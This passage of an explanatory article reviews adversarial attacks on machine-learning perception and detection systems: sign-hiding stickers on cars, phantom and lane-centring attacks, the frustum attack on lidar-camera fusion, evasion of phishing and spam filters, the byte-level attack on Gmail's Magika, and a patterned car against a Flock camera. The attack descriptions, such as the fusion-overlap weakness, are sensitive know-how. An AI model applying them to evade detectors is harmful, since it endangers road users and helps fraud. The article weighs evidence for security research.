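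To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach. To make the car detect a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign. In simplified form, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad P_{\text{appear}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j),\qquad m=\frac{d}{vt}$$

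where h_j and a_j are the success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks in segment j, d is the distance at which the car first detects the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If both attacks work half of the time in each of five segments, the hiding attack succeeds in 3.1% of approaches and the appearing attack in 96.9%. Even a hiding attack that works 90% of the time in each segment succeeds in only 59% of approaches.

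The researchers applied the formula to printed signs and to detectors they had full access to. RP2 fooled the detector in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach to the sign was 6.6%. The corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB, and 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE. SIB also has a version that makes a sign appear instead of hiding one. When the researchers transferred both versions to other models, the estimated success rates were 64.2% for making a sign appear and 12.4% for hiding one.

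Multiplying the rates treats the segments as independent. In practice, a sticker that fools the detector at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 15, so the formula probably overstates how hard hiding is. Speed also matters, because a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 miles per hour but just over 2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Under the researchers' formula, the slow drive on the roof gave the cars extra chances to store the sign.

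Wang and colleagues suggest that storing signs may be a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars, but their road tests don't show this. All six attacks on the one car that didn't store signs failed, and the car on which two of the attacks worked did store them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models could explain the failures equally well.

An attacker can exploit storage by making a false object appear for a moment. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes phantom attacks, which show a fake pedestrian or speed limit on electronic displays and may make a car brake suddenly or speed. The survey also describes an attack on lane centring, a feature that steers the car while the driver supervises. The attacker lays a patch that looks like dirty road, which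 makes the software place the lane too far to the left, so the car steers left.

### A second sensor

Many automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A sticker that changes a sign's colours doesn't change its shape, so lidar can still detect an obstacle that the camera misses. Lidar can't help with reading a speed limit, which depends on the camera alone.

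The rule for combining the sensors may itself be open to attack. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, describe a common design in which each sensor detects objects separately and the software accepts a match when

$$\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L),\,b_C\big)>\tau$$

Here b_C is the box the camera software draws around an object, b_L is the lidar's three-dimensional box, and Proj projects that lidar box onto the camera image. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and τ is a threshold.

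The comparison uses only the flat picture, so it is a weak check on distance. Suppose a real car is 20 metres ahead and an attacker fires laser pulses that imitate a car of the same size at 25 metres, on the same line of sight. In the picture, the false car's box is 0.8 times as wide and as high as the real car's box and lies inside it, so the overlap is 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the software accepts the match and may place the car too far away. The frustum attack exploits this weakness and is named after the pyramid-shaped region that a box in a picture covers in space. According to Gupta and Passerone, its inventors tested it on three lidar-only models and five models that combine lidar with a camera, including some that do so during tracking.

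The survey also lists work on attacks that use a single 3D-printed object against camera and lidar together. Fooling both sensors is harder than attacking with a printed sticker, but researchers have rarely measured how much harder. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few dealt with combined sensors and that real-world testing was limited. They demonstrated their own attack, which combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals, only in simulation.

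### Filters in layers

Online services also surround their models with other components. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so an attacker can't easily tell which change helped, as the query attacks described earlier require.

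Human reviewers can add another layer of defense. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's website to steal passwords. Its deep-learning models compare each page with the brands' real pages. The detector flags a page as phishing if the top similarity score is high and passes it as harmless if the score is low. It queues pages with scores in between for analysts, who review them and use them to improve the detector.

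The detector doesn't block the queued pages straight away, so the intended victims have to spot them themselves. The researchers showed some of these pages to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Participants easily spotted the badly made pages, but the best ones deceived most of them, including IT experts. To succeed, a phishing attacker therefore has to confuse the detector without alarming the victim.

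An extra component can also give the attacker an easier target. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attachment and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika rather than the scanners, so that a malicious PDF, for example, would go to a scanner for Windows programs.

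Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same parameters, so the attack was white-box. The researchers chose replacement bytes much as attackers search for the trigger words described earlier. Changing 13 of the 1,536 bytes Magika reads from a file misled it 90% of the time. That rate applies to Magika alone, but with Gmail's permission the researchers also got malware samples through the whole pipeline, sending them only to themselves.

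### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

In August 2026 a privacy project attracted attention with a test on a Flock surveillance camera. Many American police forces use Flock's cameras, which read licence plates and identify vehicles. Bill Swearingen, a security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past one. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

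Swearingen developed and tested the pattern on other software. His project, noRecognition, trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The model generated a pattern, checked whether a detector still recognised the covered object, and adjusted the pattern if it did. Fast Company (2026) reports 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen reports patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors tested. TechSpot links some of these detectors to systems associated with Flock.

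The drive involved a Flock camera, but TechSpot gives no detection rate, number of passes or comparison with an unpatterned Yaris. It also doesn't establish that the camera was running any of the 11 detectors. The evidence that the patterns worked against the camera is therefore Swearingen's word, and noRecognition sells clothing with such patterns. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, wrote that the patterns "can successfully prevent surveillance cameras from detecting vehicles", a stronger claim than these measurements support. The car also remains visible in the recording, so a person who watches the footage can still find it.

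Other opponents of the cameras have used simpler methods. NPR's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) found that people in at least 36 states had vandalized cameras by sawing them down, shooting at them, or covering them in paint and stickers.

### What attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by a gradient-based attack. They then asked a security company for pages that its phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. NIST describes the sample as 4,600 pages marked uncertain, while the researchers' slides list about 9,000 uncertain samples for that month.

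Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and identified 100 adversarial examples, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page. They found no sign of optimisation. Because the subset was small, the 100 examples don't show how common such tricks are.

The identity-checking company ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when fraudsters were claiming unemployment benefits under other people's names. According to NIST, they wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up photographs and videos of other people. The count covers only attempts that ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeeded.

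Some fraud did succeed. NIST cites a New Jersey man who, according to prosecutors, wore various wigs and got fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million scheme. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, which probably describes the same case, records at least 180 false claims in California and at least $3.4 million in payments.

Whether these are adversarial examples depends on the definition.

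| Input | Narrow definition: a small, worst-case change to an ordinary input | Broad definition: any input designed to cause a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped or blurred phishing page | Doubtful: it may resemble the original, but nobody searched for the worst change | Yes, if the attacker made the change to evade the detector |
| Mask worn to pass as someone else | No | Yes |
| Another person's photograph or a deepfake | No | Yes, for the check that a live person is present |
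| Wig and fake licence | No | It depends on which check failed |

In the last two rows, the face-matching model may not have made an error. A photograph of the account holder should match the account holder, so the system's mistake is accepting a photograph as a live person. Similarly, if a fake licence carries the fraudster's own picture, the face does match the licence, and the system's mistake is accepting the licence as genuine.

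The broad definition also requires intent, which is hard to establish from a web page. An attacker may have blurred a logo to evade detection or copied it badly. NIST lists the phishing and ID.me cases as real-world evasion attacks, although elsewhere it defines adversarial examples as similar to the original sample.

### Whether optimised attacks matter

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the strategy that achieves their goal with the least effort, and that researchers measure that effort badly by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an optimisation algorithm. This doesn't establish that optimised attacks are only a laboratory concern.

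For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and usually can't query it. It also repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it isn't an independent finding.

The phishing sample is also likely to miss optimised attacks, because it contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. Optimisation can make a detector confidently classify a phishing page as harmless, and such a page never reaches the analysts' queue. Analysts are most likely to see crude changes that leave the detector's score in the middle of its range.

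Samples of attacks that got past the filters are also incomplete. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of messages that had passed every security layer at five companies, but only those that recipients recognised and reported. They had to build a tool to get around cloaking, which hides the malicious page from automated scanners. An attacker who can hide the page this way doesn't need to fool an image classifier.

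An investigator who has the input may still be unable to tell how someone made it. Apruzzese and colleagues call for forensic methods for adversarial examples. They answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The cheapest method of attack can also change. A security practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says the main cost is building a tool that produces varied attacks, not the optimisation itself. Suppose a crudely altered page costs $1 and gets through one time in 20, while an optimised page costs $5 and gets through nine times in ten. Each success then costs $20 with crude pages and about $5.60 with optimised ones. If the tool costs $10,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 700 successes. If someone publishes the tool for free, the optimised method is cheaper from the start.

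Several obstacles to an attack are already small for some targets. *Raze to the ground* (2023) presents an optimised attack that badly degraded machine-learning phishing detectors with just 30 queries, without changing how the page looks. Swearingen ran millions of tests from home and, according to Fast Company, used AI to build the model and to generate and test patterns. When a model is published, attackers already have access to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, could test attacks on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that people use on the road, because its code is public.

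Gmail is the clearest example of a deployed system that was easier to attack with optimisation than without it. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious work. Nasr and colleagues found it easier to use a standard gradient method to mislead Magika, the model Gmail uses to decide which scanner should check a file. They carried out the attack as research, so it is evidence that a criminal could have done the same, but not that any did.

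Nasr and colleagues also developed a defence that relies on keeping a few secrets from the attacker, and Google deployed it in Gmail. Against the defended model, an attacker with ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. A defence that depends on secrecy would fail the white-box tests researchers usually prefer. Their standard is instead that the model should no longer be the weakest part of the system.
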